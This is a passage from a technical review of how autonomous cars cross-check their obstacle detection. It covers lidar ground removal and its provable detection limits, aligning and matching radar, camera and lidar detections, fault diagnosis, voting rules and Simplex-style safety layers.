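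Some trackers, such as the one in *A Cluster-Based Weighted Feature Similarity Moving Target Tracking Algorithm* (2021), also discard fixed objects. Engineers have to remove this step when they adapt such a tracker into a checker.

### Separating obstacles from the road with lidar

A typical rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle, and measures a distance with every laser at each step of its rotation. Software can store the distances as a range image, with one row per laser and one column per step. The main lidar on Waymo's recording cars has 64 lasers and a step of 0.136 degrees, so its range image has 64 rows and about 2,650 columns.

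Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, describe a fast method that finds obstacles directly in this image. Other researchers call it Depth Clustering. It takes two successive beams in a column and calculates the slope of the line between the points they hit:

α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Δz is the difference in height between the two points, and Δx is the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road α is 0 degrees, and on the back of a truck it is 90.

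Distance errors can make individual slopes jump, so the software first smooths the slopes in each column. It then labels the lowest row as ground, except where the slope is 45 degrees or more, which suggests a wall. It spreads the label from there to neighbours above, below, left and right whose slope differs by less than 5 degrees, and treats everything the label does not reach as an obstacle. Only sudden changes in slope stop the spread, so the software can handle a road that rises or curves gently, unlike a method that assumes the ground is a flat plane.

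The second stage groups the remaining points into objects. For two neighbouring beams, the software draws a line between the points they hit and measures the angle β at which it meets the longer beam:

β = arctan(d₂ sin ψ / (d₁ − d₂ cos ψ))

Here d₁ is the longer distance, d₂ the shorter one and ψ the angle between the beams. If β is larger than 10 degrees, the points belong to the same object. At 20 metres, side-by-side beams from Waymo's lidar are about 5 centimetres apart. A 10-centimetre difference in depth gives a β of 25 degrees, so the points stay together, while a 1-metre difference gives less than 3 degrees and separates them.

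The rule fails on a wall that runs almost parallel to the beams, because neighbouring points on the wall differ greatly in depth and the software splits the wall into pieces. At long range, the software can merge two people standing close together. Neither error necessarily matters for collision avoidance, which requires only the total area that the obstacles occupy.

Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss tested the method on 30 scans they had divided into objects by hand. They counted an object as found if one of the software's groups overlapped it by at least 80 per cent of the points. With the 10-degree setting, the method outperformed one that sorts points into a grid on the ground, whatever the grid size. It did about as well as a much slower method that groups points by their distance from each other. The test measures how well the method separates objects, so an obstacle split in two could count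 as a failure even if a car would have avoided both pieces.

### Which obstacles the lidar must find

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) developed a detectability model to identify which obstacles the ground-removal step is certain to keep. The model is a formula that uses an obstacle's size and distance and the lidar's properties to determine whether the software will detect it. They analysed a simplified version of Depth Clustering, which processes each column separately, without smoothing, and labels a point as an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

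The model has three constraints. Every beam that meets a solid surface within range must return a strong enough signal. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres, so the model guarantees detection of a 6-centimetre-wide signpost only within about 25 metres. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle. On Waymo's car, the lowest beam meets the road 6.7 metres away, so detecting anything closer requires another lidar mounted lower.

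Now take an upright obstacle of height h, at distance D on a flat road. Call the lowest beam that hits it r. Beam r−1, just below, hits the road, and beam r+1 is just above. If the lidar is at height H_L and beam r points down at angle ξ_r, the beam's height at the obstacle is:

H_r(D) = H_L − D tan ξ_r

Theorem 1 states that the software detects the obstacle if and only if one of two conditions holds:

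1. H_r(D) ≤ h < H_{r+1}(D), and arctan(H_r(D) / |D − H_L/tan ξ_{r−1}|) is greater than the 10-degree threshold.
2. h ≥ H_{r+1}(D).

In the first case, only one beam hits the obstacle, and the line from the last road point to that hit must be steeper than 10 degrees for the software to detect the obstacle. In the second case, at least two beams hit the obstacle, and the software always detects it. The slope rises in two changes from 0 degrees on the road to 90 degrees between the two hits, so at least one change is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold.

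Suppose a lidar is 2.184 metres above the road, as on Waymo's car, and its beams are 0.2 degrees apart. An obstacle stands 40 metres away. The beam at 3.2 degrees hits the road at 39.1 metres, the beam at 3.0 degrees hits the obstacle 9 centimetres above the road, and the beam at 2.8 degrees hits it at 23 centimetres. The slope from the road up to the first hit on the obstacle is only about 5 degrees, so that hit alone is not enough to distinguish the obstacle from road. The software therefore detects the obstacle if it is at least 23 centimetres tall and otherwise treats it as road.

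This minimum height moves up and down with distance, depending on where the beams happen to fall, but a simple rule covers the worst case. An obstacle at least two beam gaps tall always catches two beams. At distance D, a gap of 0.2 degrees is about 0.0035 × D, so:

guaranteed distance ≈ h / 0.007

The detector is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall at 71 metres or less. For a tyre lying flat, about 20 centimetres high, the distance is 29 metres. That is enough room to stop from 50 km/h, which takes about 21 metres, but not from motorway speed.

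Bansal and colleagues do this more exactly, by calculating the minimum height at every distance and drawing a straight line that stays above all the values. For Waymo's lidar, the minimum was under half a metre throughout its 75-metre range. In a later simulation, they used a coarser lidar, with 32 beams spread over 41 degrees and a nominal range of 100 metres. The speed limit they calculated for that car implies that detection of the back of a saloon car, which they took to be 0.75 metres high, is guaranteed only within about 21 metres.

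The model also covers obstacles that lean or hang above the road. The software treats a surface that rises at less than 10 degrees as road. Some beams pass under a semitrailer like those in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes and hit the road beyond, but two beams that hit its side still satisfy the second condition. The paper also gives results for sloping roads and errors in measured distance, but the published minimum heights do not include either.

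### The test on Waymo's recordings

Bansal and colleagues then ran the detector on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of drives in which people have marked the surrounding objects with boxes. Because they had to inspect every apparent miss by hand, they used only 16 clear-weather scenes, picked at random from the 202 in the validation set. The scenes included city streets, residential areas with pedestrians, and motorways.

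| Step | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| All labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| At least 6.7 metres away | 93,030 |
| Posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Matched automatically | 7,402 |
| Unmatched because the label was wrong, according to the researchers | 153 |
| Unmatched because the detector had split the obstacle | 10 |
| Remaining misses | 0 |

An obstacle counted as matched if the detector covered at least 75 per cent of its width and did not overestimate its distance by more than 10 centimetres plus 5 per cent of the distance. At 40 metres, that allows an overestimate of up to 2.1 metres. In most of the 163 unmatched cases, the researchers judged that the labelled box was larger than the object or misplaced, which made a good detection look inadequate. The ten split detections were all of one vehicle in successive frames.

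These explanations are plausible, but the result depends on them. The automatic comparison gives a miss rate of 2.2 per cent, which manual inspection reduces to zero. The researchers who made those judgements were defending the detector, and the paper mentions no independent reviewer.

Even if the detector truly had no misses in the test, it could still miss obstacles in use. If it misses each obstacle with probability p, the chance of no misses in 7,565 independent trials is (1 − p)^7565. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0004, so the test could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only miss rates above about 4 in 10,000. But successive frames show the same vehicles from nearly the same angle, so the trials are not independent. If each obstacle appeared in 50 frames on average, the test would contain only about 150 separate obstacles, and the limit would rise to 2 in 100.

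The test was also fairly easy. Most vehicles and people are much taller than the half-metre limit, and Bansal and colleagues call the absence of misses unsurprising. A tyre or a plank would have tested the limit better. The test may also have overlooked some misses, since people are less likely to label an object that the lidar barely registered.

The researchers counted the obstacles the detector missed but did not count false detections. A detector that reported an obstacle everywhere would also have had no misses, but it would have prevented the car from ever moving.

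### What "verifiable" covers

Bansal and colleagues call an algorithm verifiable if people can analyse it fully and establish how its inputs cause its results. They have strong grounds for calling the detector verifiable, because the detectability model describes its limits as heights, widths and slopes, which an engineer can measure and a regulator can write into a rule. No comparable description exists for the neural networks that a car would use for the same task.

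The lidar proof limits misses but not false detections, so the detector may count a patch of spray or a steep kerb as an obstacle without contradicting the theorem. In radar, CFAR instead limits false detections from noise, without limiting misses.

The proof also covers only the ground-removal step, in a simpler form than Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss published. Their version includes smoothing that could blur a small change of slope, such as one caused by a single beam on a low obstacle. Later steps filter out noise and draw a boundary around each object, and a filter that discards small groups of points could remove an obstacle that ground removal had correctly kept. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that these steps lie outside the model and leave them to future work. The proof is a short piece of geometry written by hand. The longer version of the paper misprints one of the angles in the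 first condition, but the proof beneath it uses the correct angle.

The most serious limitation is the assumption that every beam returns. Fog, smoke, dust and rain shorten the lidar's range and can reflect a beam early, creating a false point. Glass, mirror-like surfaces and very dark materials can also prevent a return. The theorem does not apply in these conditions, and the detector's output may not show this. The car therefore needs a separate way to recognise such conditions. Bansal and colleagues treat that as a different problem, for which other researchers have proposed solutions.

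### Radar processing that is itself learned

Many newer radar systems replace part of the classical chain with a neural network. Engert and colleagues use classical signal processing to produce a set of points. A network then uses these points to detect vehicles and estimate their position, size and heading. *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) also keeps CFAR and DBSCAN in a system built around learned detection. Other networks skip CFAR and work directly on the map because, as Pandharipande and colleagues explain, the CFAR threshold discards information about weakly reflecting and stationary objects.

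That information could help a radar to find pedestrians, but a learned radar detector is a weaker check on a camera network. Engineers cannot trace its misses to a threshold or a minimum number of points, or calculate its false-alarm rate from a formula. Like the camera network, it also depends on training examples. Where a network follows a classical first stage, CFAR may discard a weak echo before the network receives it, or the network may ignore one that CFAR kept.

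Engert and colleagues add a classical check after the network to restore some of the physics. For each vehicle the network detects, software calculates the radar points it should produce, given which sides face the radar, how strongly they reflect and how the wheels turn. The software then compares the expected and measured points using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one pattern would have to shift to become the other. If they match poorly, the software corrects the vehicle's heading.

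On 1,192 frames of real radar data, this improved heading accuracy by about 19 per cent compared with the network alone. But the check starts from a vehicle that the network has reported, so it cannot find one that the network missed.

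## Comparing the two detectors while the car drives

The camera network and the radar each produce a list of objects many times a second. Before comparing the lists, the software has to convert them to the same time and coordinates. It then pairs detections that could be of the same object and treats unpaired ones as possible errors. A fault in an early step, such as a timing error from a slow clock, can leave detections unpaired even when both detectors worked.

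### Aligning the clocks

Cameras typically capture 30 to 60 frames a second and lidars 10 to 20, according to *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Radars run at other rates. The car's computers can share one clock through gPTP, a protocol for synchronising devices on a network, but the sensors still measure at different moments. The simplest remedy is to pair each radar output with the nearest camera frame. At 30 frames a second, that frame may be 17 milliseconds away. If the car is closing on an object at 20 metres per second, the distance changes by a third of a metre in that time, which is more than a radar's usual error. The software can correct most of this difference by shifting one detection to match the object's estimated speed.

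A rotating lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, so a single time stamp for the scan is wrong for most of its points. *CATS-V2V* (2025), which presents a dataset of recorded drives, measured the effect by how well lidar and camera outlines of the same object overlapped in the image, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. Matching by time stamp gave an average of 0.37. A correction for each frame raised this to 0.45, and a correction for each object, based on when the lidar hit it, raised it to 0.46.

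Triggering the sensors electronically still leaves a delay to measure. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) tested several delays between lidar and camera, and the best was 30 milliseconds in one set of measurements and 65 in another. The test car, driving at 30 km/h, moved 29 centimetres in the 35 milliseconds between those two values.

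Clock errors also distort the car's estimate of its own movement, which the software needs to compare successive frames. *The Matter of Time* (2021) reports that a 40-millisecond offset between a camera and a motion sensor could cause a 10-metre error in the estimated position.

### Calibrating positions

Calibration determines each sensor's position and direction on the car. If the camera is 2 metres behind the radar, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of the radar is 42 metres ahead of the camera, and the software has to allow for this. Errors in direction usually matter more than errors in position. For a camera about 1.6 metres above the road, Cheng and Cao calculated that an error of half a degree in its downward tilt shifts an object's estimated position by 2.7 to 4 metres, while an error of 5 centimetres in its height shifts it by about 0.7 metres.

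Workshops calibrate radar with targets such as corner reflectors, which return a strong echo from a known place. But vibration, temperature changes and minor collisions can move the sensors afterwards (Cholakkal, Arrigoni and Braghin, *RLCNet*, 2025), so researchers have developed methods that recalibrate while the car drives. Cheng and Cao use a neural network to recognise the same object in radar and camera data. The software gathers many such pairs over perhaps five minutes, discards those that fit badly, and calculates how to convert image positions into radar positions. Calibrating separately for near and far objects cut the remaining error from 73–88 pixels to 43–53. RLCNet instead uses a network to estimate the misalignment of camera, radar and lidar directly. It averages the estimates over time and rejects outliers, so that one bad frame does not shift the calibration.

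Recalibration can hide the errors that a cross-check is meant to find, because it adjusts the sensors until they agree. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) estimates a radar's position and clock offset together, and its method penalises solutions that leave too few matched detections. If a camera network consistently places objects too far away, such a procedure may adjust the calibration to compensate, so that the detectors appear to agree. Recalibration is less likely to hide a single missed pedestrian, because one pedestrian hardly affects a calibration based on hundreds of objects.

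With the calibration known, the software converts each detection into common coordinates. A radar detection at range r and angle θ becomes:

x = r sin θ, y = r cos θ

Here x is the distance to the side and y is the distance ahead. The uncertainty has to be converted too, because an angular error of 1.5 degrees shifts the position sideways by about 1 metre at a range of 37 metres, but by only 13 centimetres at 5 metres.

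### Matching the detections

Suppose the camera network places a pedestrian 40 metres away, with a typical error of 4 metres in distance and 0.2 degrees in direction. The radar reports an object at 37 metres, 1 degree to one side, with typical errors of 0.2 metres and 1.5 degrees. To judge whether these could be the same object, the software divides each squared difference by the combined variance of the two measurements and adds the results:

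d² = (difference in distance)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) + (difference in angle)² / (φ₁² + φ₂²)

The σ terms are the two sensors' distance errors and the φ terms their angular errors. For the pedestrian:

d² = 3² / (4² + 0.2²) + 1² / (0.2² + 1.5²) = 0.56 + 0.44 = 1.0

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a difference measured in units of the expected error. If both detections come from one object and the errors follow a bell curve, d² exceeds a value g with probability e^(−g/2). Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives g = 5.99, so a gate at that value accepts 95 per cent of correct pairs. The pedestrian detections are well inside this gate. For comparisons with more than two measurements, engineers can take the threshold from a statistical table, as *FusionSORT* (2025) notes.

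Some systems use a fixed gate in metres instead. Cheng and Cao use 3 metres, and *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses 2.5. The two detections in the example are 3.07 metres apart, so both gates would reject the pair, although the camera's uncertainty easily explains the gap. At short range, a fixed gate may be too wide and pair a pedestrian with a bollard beside her. A gate based on expected error also adapts over time. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), the gate around a tracked car widens when no sensor has measured the car for a while.

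The 95 per cent gate in the example extends 9.8 metres nearer and farther than the camera's estimate and 3.7 degrees, or about 2.6 metres, to each side. A gate this large can hide a miss. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian at 33 metres but reports another directly behind her at 40, while the radar detects only the nearer one. Then d² is 7²/16.04, or 3.1, so the software pairs the two detections and finds nothing wrong.

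Narrowing the gate causes false disagreements. A 95 per cent gate rejects one correct pair in 20, which at 10 comparisons a second means one false disagreement every two seconds for each object. A 99.9 per cent gate, with a threshold of 13.8, produces one every 100 seconds per object, but it reaches almost 15 metres each way. Both rates assume that errors vary randomly between frames, which a calibration error does not. In the earlier example, a half-degree tilt made a person at 40 metres appear to be at 52. With the error figures used here, the difference in distance alone gives a d² of 9.0, so the 95 per cent gate would reject the pair in frame after frame.

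When several objects are close together, the software also has to choose among the possible pairs. Suppose camera detection A has a d² of 1.0 with radar detection 1 and 2.0 with radar detection 2. Camera detection B has a d² of 1.5 with radar detection 1 and is outside the gate for radar detection 2. If the software takes the closest pair first, it joins A to 1 and leaves B and 2 without partners, which creates two false disagreements. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 matches all four detections. The Hungarian (or Munkres) algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total d², and all three teams described above that matched objects across sensors use it.

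### Unmatched detections

An ordinary tracker, such as the one on the racing car, starts a new track when a detection is unmatched. In a cross-check, unmatched detections are the main result. An unmatched detection from the radar or the camera network may be false, or the other detector may have missed a real object. Antonante and colleagues ignore objects outside the shared field of view or more than 5 metres from a drivable lane.

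Unmatched detections are common even with good sensors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran a camera network and a lidar network on the nuScenes recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found.

| Distance | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 10% | 14% | 5% | 71% |
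| 10 to 30 m | 11% | 23% | 20% | 46% |
| 30 to 50 m | 8% | 27% | 35% | 30% |
| Over 50 m | 4% | 19% | 58% | 19% |
| All distances | 9% | 22% | 31% | 38% |

The two networks disagreed about 31 per cent of the objects. Both missed another 31 per cent, which comparing them could not flag. These figures overstate how many objects were missed outright, because an object counted as found only if the detected box overlapped the true one by 30 per cent. A pedestrian's box half a metre out of place would count as a miss. But a cross-check must also handle misplaced boxes, and a car that reacted to every such disagreement could hardly drive.

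The usual defence against false alarms is to wait and see whether the disagreement lasts. Suppose a radar produces a ghost in 1 frame in 10,000. At 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the car would get 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car raises an alarm only when the same unmatched detection appears in three successive frames, and ghosts in different frames are unrelated, the probability of a false alarm drops to 1 in a trillion per frame.

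The three-frame rule is much weaker against reflection ghosts that recur. It leaves 0.9 alarms an hour if each ghost has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, and 2.9 if the chance is 90 per cent.

Waiting from the first frame to the third also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. The delay grows if the radar detects a real pedestrian only intermittently. With an 80 per cent chance of detection in each frame, the radar has a 72 per cent chance of three detections in a row within five frames, or half a second. Accepting any three detections in five frames raises this to 94 per cent, but also lets through intermittent ghosts.

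### Predicting what the radar should measure

Matching positions uses only a small part of the radar data. The heading check that Engert and colleagues published in November 2026 uses more, because it predicts the radar points that a reported vehicle should produce. Their network takes radar data as input, so the check uses only one sensor, but the calculation could start equally well from a vehicle reported by a camera network.

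The network represents the vehicle as a box with a position, length, width and heading. The software divides the box into 10-centimetre squares and keeps those within 30 centimetres of the edge, which is roughly how far radar waves penetrate a car. For each remaining square, it uses the distance and the angle at which the waves arrive to calculate how strong the echo should be. It also calculates how many radar points the square should produce. It adds extra points at the wheels because parts of a turning wheel move at speeds from zero to twice the car's speed, and the radar separates them into several detections by their Doppler shifts.

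If half the points are where the model predicts and the other half are 40 centimetres away, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured patterns is 20 centimetres. The software calculates a separate Wasserstein distance for the points' positions, their number and their strength. It repeats this for 21 headings, from 10 degrees on one side of the network's estimate to 10 degrees on the other. It rescales the distances for each property so that the best heading scores 0 and the worst scores 1. It then adds each heading's three scores and chooses the heading with the lowest total.

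On the 1,192 test frames, the check reduced the share with a heading error of 5 degrees or more from 23.7 to 15.9 per cent, and the average error from 3.5 to 2.8 degrees. But the check is imprecise. When the team gave it the true heading on another set of frames, its recommended changes averaged 3.35 degrees, about as much as the network's average error. The team also recorded only one car, indoors, using a stationary radar with a maximum range of 25 metres, and several settings in the model are specific to that radar.

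The tests show that the method can find a wrong heading, which matters for predicting where a vehicle will go. In its present form it cannot reject a ghost, because the rescaling always makes one heading score best, even if the box contains only stray reflections. A version that kept the original distances could reject a box when no heading fitted well, though the researchers did not test one. No version could find a vehicle that the network missed.

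### Checking a radar detection in the camera image

A check that starts from the radar can find obstacles that the camera network misses. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a simple one, built in June 2026 on a golf cart with a car radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal. The system has no neural network. The radar detects a possible obstacle, and a classical test on the image checks whether anything is there.

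Once the radar has tracked an object for three updates in a row, the software marks the part of the image where an object up to 2.2 metres tall would appear. An edge-detection algorithm then checks that region for sharp changes in brightness. If at least 2.5 per cent of the pixels are edges, the software accepts the obstacle. The cart brakes if the obstacle is between 3 and 25 metres away and the cart would reach it in under 3.5 seconds.

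To test the threshold, the first author labelled 317 regions that the radar had proposed, of which 159 contained an obstacle and 158 did not. The published precision and recall give these counts:

| Edge pixels required | Obstacles accepted (of 159) | Empty regions accepted (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 159 | 143 |
| 2.5% (used on the cart) | 158 | 80 |
| 5% | 131 | 27 |
| 8% | 130 | 24 |
| 10% | 125 | 24 |
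| 15% | 74 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5 per cent would remove two thirds of the false confirmations, but the test would then reject 28 real obstacles instead of one. Akula and colleagues chose the lower threshold because a missed obstacle is worse than unnecessary braking.

If half of the radar's proposals are real obstacles, passing the test at that threshold raises the probability of an obstacle from 50 to 66 per cent, and failing it lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. The test is therefore much better at dismissing radar ghosts than at confirming that a camera network missed something. It rejected only one real obstacle, which is too few to establish how often this happens. The paper shows a corrugated metal sheet at 10.7 metres whose region contained only 0.3 per cent edge pixels, and the test could dismiss a real obstacle with a plain surface like this.

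Precision, the share of accepted regions that contained an obstacle, fell to 27 per cent in the evening. The researchers blame street lights and reflections, but the reason may instead be that the evening sample had only 14 obstacles among 92 regions, so false confirmations were bound to make up more of the total. The test accepted 38 of the 78 empty evening regions, or 49 per cent, compared with 53 per cent on controlled daytime drives and 52 per cent in ordinary daytime traffic. On this evidence, the edge test was no worse in the evening, but it accepted about half of the empty regions in all three conditions.

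The cart braked in all 33 staged tests with an obstacle in its way. It also braked in all three tests where the objects stood beside its path. Akula and colleagues expect that a higher threshold would reduce such braking, but these were real objects with edges, so the fault may be in how the system decides what is in its path. The cart braked in 29 of 33 sessions of ordinary driving, and the researchers found a real obstacle in its path each time. This is better than expected from the results on empty regions, perhaps because few ghosts were close enough for long enough to trigger the brakes.

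The edge test cannot find an obstacle that the radar missed. The figure of 158 out of 159 does not include such cases, because every labelled region came from the radar. On a car with a camera network, the test could examine each radar detection that the network did not match. Because it would use the same camera as the network but a different method, it might find an unfamiliar object that the network did not recognise, but not one hidden by glare or darkness.

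### Finding out which detector is wrong

When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera network does not, comparing the two cannot show which is right. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest using recent history to decide. Software would predict the current scene from previous frames and the car's own movement, then compare each sensor's data with the prediction. If both sensors have detected a pedestrian for two seconds and the camera loses her while she should still be in view, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

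Zhou and colleagues proposed this method without testing it, and it has an obvious weakness. Its predictions rely on past observations, which are a better guide to objects that disappear than to objects that have just appeared. When a child steps out from behind a parked van, the sensor that misses her matches the prediction better than the sensor that detects her.

A third channel gives more direct evidence. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, and those two agree with each other, the camera is probably wrong. Antonante and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formal method of fault diagnosis. They give each possible fault a variable f, which is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it is not. The software then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed comparisons:

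minimise f₁ + f₂ + … so that every failed comparison involves at least one fault

In the example, one camera fault explains both failures. Otherwise, the lidar and radar must both have had the same error, which requires two faults, so the software marks the camera as faulty.

The researchers also worked out when such a diagnosis is certain to be correct. They call a set of comparisons κ-diagnosable if the results always identify the faults, provided there are no more than κ of them. If each comparison involves two possible faults, and N is the total number of possible faults, one condition is:

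κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

With two detectors that can each have one fault, the limit is one half, so comparing them cannot identify even a single fault. With three detectors, the limit is one, and the software can identify any single fault if it compares every pair.

This guarantee depends on how reliable the comparisons are. The team's system had four components (camera, lidar, radar and fusion) and 18 comparisons, which looked for missing or extra objects, wrong positions and wrong classes. If a comparison fails whenever at least one of the faults it checks for is present, the system can identify up to five faults at once. If a comparison may pass when all of those faults are present, because the errors match, the number falls to three. If it may pass when any of them is present, the number is zero. The last case is realistic because the team's comparison for missing objects only checks whether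 the two lists are equally long. If the camera misses one obstacle and reports another that doesn't exist, the comparison passes.

For this reason the researchers also built a probabilistic version. It learns from labelled examples how often each fault occurs and how often each comparison detects it or gives a false alarm. It then chooses the most probable combination of faults. The researchers tested this version in a simulator with Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in ten difficult situations such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle.

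The probabilistic version correctly judged 93.3 per cent of the possible faults as present or absent. Most faults are absent most of the time, so this measure makes every method look better than it is. The probabilistic version found only 67 per cent of the faults that were present, and 85 per cent of the faults it reported were real. A much simpler rule, which uses an engineer's ranking of the components by reliability and always attributes the fault to the lower-ranked one, scored 92.4 per cent, less than one percentage point lower. Adding comparisons between successive moments raised the probabilistic version's accuracy only to 93.6 per cent.

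In a further simulation, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected the deer, the camera network did not, and the software correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision. When the car came closer, the lidar network also missed the deer. A simple majority vote would then have identified the radar as faulty, because the other two detectors reported an empty road. The alarm stopped while the deer was briefly outside the radar's view, because no other detector reported it. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the software should keep track of an object that leaves a sensor's view, since it is unlikely to have vanished.

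Detecting a fault is easier than identifying it, and the simplest rule did this best. Raising an alarm after any failed comparison was correct for 89 per cent of the test samples, compared with 77 per cent for the probabilistic version, which sometimes classified a failed comparison as a false alarm. A car could use the simple rule to raise the alarm and the probabilistic one to estimate which detector is at fault.

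## What the car does when the detectors disagree

When only one detector reports an obstacle, the car usually has to act before the software can determine which one is right. In an experiment in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), two neural networks classified the same inputs, and the system accepted an answer only if they agreed. If they disagreed, it gave a third possible output, "undecided". A program that sorts photographs can set undecided cases aside, but if a moving car drives on, the result is the same as if it had decided that the road was clear.

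### Counting reports

Let m₁ be the probability that channel 1 misses an obstacle in the car's path, and g₁ the probability that it reports a ghost on an empty stretch of road. Channel 2 has the probabilities m₂ and g₂. Suppose the channels fail independently. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle:

misses = m₁m₂

ghosts = g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂

If it brakes only when both do:

misses = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

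ghosts = g₁g₂

If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it, but it also brakes for every ghost from either channel. Requiring both reports avoids braking for ghosts that only one channel reports, but the car then misses any obstacle that either channel misses. The formulas subtract the products to avoid counting an occasion twice when both channels are wrong.

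With three channels, the car can brake when at least two report an obstacle:

misses = m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃ − 2m₁m₂m₃

The formula for ghosts is the same, with g in place of m. In the table, each channel is assumed to miss 1 obstacle in 100 and to report a ghost on 1 empty stretch in 1,000.

| The car brakes if | Misses per million obstacles | Ghosts per million empty stretches |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel reports an obstacle | 10,000 | 1,000 |
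| Either of two does | 100 | 1,999 |
| Both of two do | 19,900 | 1 |
| Any of three does | 1 | 2,997 |
| At least two of three do | 298 | 3 |
| All three do | 29,701 | 0.001 |

With two channels, each rule reduces one kind of error and roughly doubles the other. Tesla's emergency braking in the Delray Beach crash needed radar and camera to agree, so it had the low ghost rate and high miss rate shown in the third row. A two-out-of-three vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single channel, but it needs two more sensors and still misses three times as many obstacles as a two-channel system that brakes when either channel reports one.

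The two columns also count different things. A car encounters far more empty stretches of road than obstacles in its path. If there are 1,000 empty stretches for every obstacle, adding a second channel and braking when either channel reports an obstacle prevents 9,900 misses per million obstacles but causes 999,000 extra ghost brakings. That is about 100 ghost brakings for each miss prevented, so the rule reduces harm only if a miss is more than about 100 times as harmful as a ghost braking.

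*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its motorway traffic-jam system. It uses a two-out-of-three vote to show how redundancy can reduce testing. In an invented example, three sensors each meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. Adjusted for the small sample, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The formula then gives about 1.1 misses in 100,000 for the vote. Engineers who tested the car only as a whole would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate.

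This hundredfold reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this because the sensors are of different types, and they call it a first analysis. A shared cause of failure, such as fog, would raise the estimate.

A vote can also miss more obstacles than the best channel would alone. If one channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the other two each miss 1 in 20, the vote misses 2.6 in 1,000. This happens because the two poor channels can outvote the good one, as they would have in the deer simulation described earlier.

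### Checking the planned path

A checker can also test the main system's planned path against the obstacles the checker itself has detected, and veto the path if it would hit one. In simulations from *The Safety Shell* (2023), one channel places a pedestrian safely away from the road while another places her dangerously close. The software checks the first channel's path against the second channel's map and predicts a collision. When the researchers removed an object from the first channel's map, a car with only that channel crashed in every run. None of the five designs with some form of redundancy did. When the researchers put the fault in both channels, collisions increased in three of those five designs.

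*Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), a patent application by the robotaxi company Zoox, describes a similar veto. A secondary system, which may use only lidar and radar, receives the planned path and calculates the probability of a collision. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the system brakes as hard as the car can. It also checks for signs that the main system has failed, such as a path that jumps from the previous one or that the car could not physically follow. In those cases it stops the car gently, switching to hard braking if a collision becomes likely. The application describes a possible design and does not show whether Zoox's cars use it.

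For obstacles in the path, a veto has the same error rates as braking whenever either detector reports an obstacle, because the main system responds to what it detects and the checker stops the car for anything that only it detects. False detections beside the path cause no braking. A veto can also catch a planning error, where the main system detects an obstacle but still steers towards it.

### The simplex design

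This kind of override is an example of a general design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. Sha is also one of the researchers behind Perception Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running.

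A simplex system normally runs on a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, and a monitor can switch it to a simple controller that engineers have verified. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident, so engineers must design the switching rule for each application. The safety argument then depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so the capable controller can be as complicated as its designers like. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts this design to cover the risk that remains after testing and verification.

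Bansal and colleagues apply it to perception. Their mission layer is Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and their safety layer is the classical lidar detector with the detectability model. The safety layer decides whether to brake as follows:

1. Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, take the safety layer's obstacles one at a time.
2. If the mission layer's detections already cover an obstacle, go on to the next.
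3. If they do not, work out everywhere the obstacle could be in the time the car needs to stop, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration. If it could meet the car on its planned path, brake.
4. If no obstacle requires braking, leave the mission layer in control.

The safety layer acts only when the lidar detector reports an obstacle that Apollo does not. If only Apollo reports an obstacle, Apollo responds to it as usual. The car therefore reacts to anything either detector reports, including false detections.

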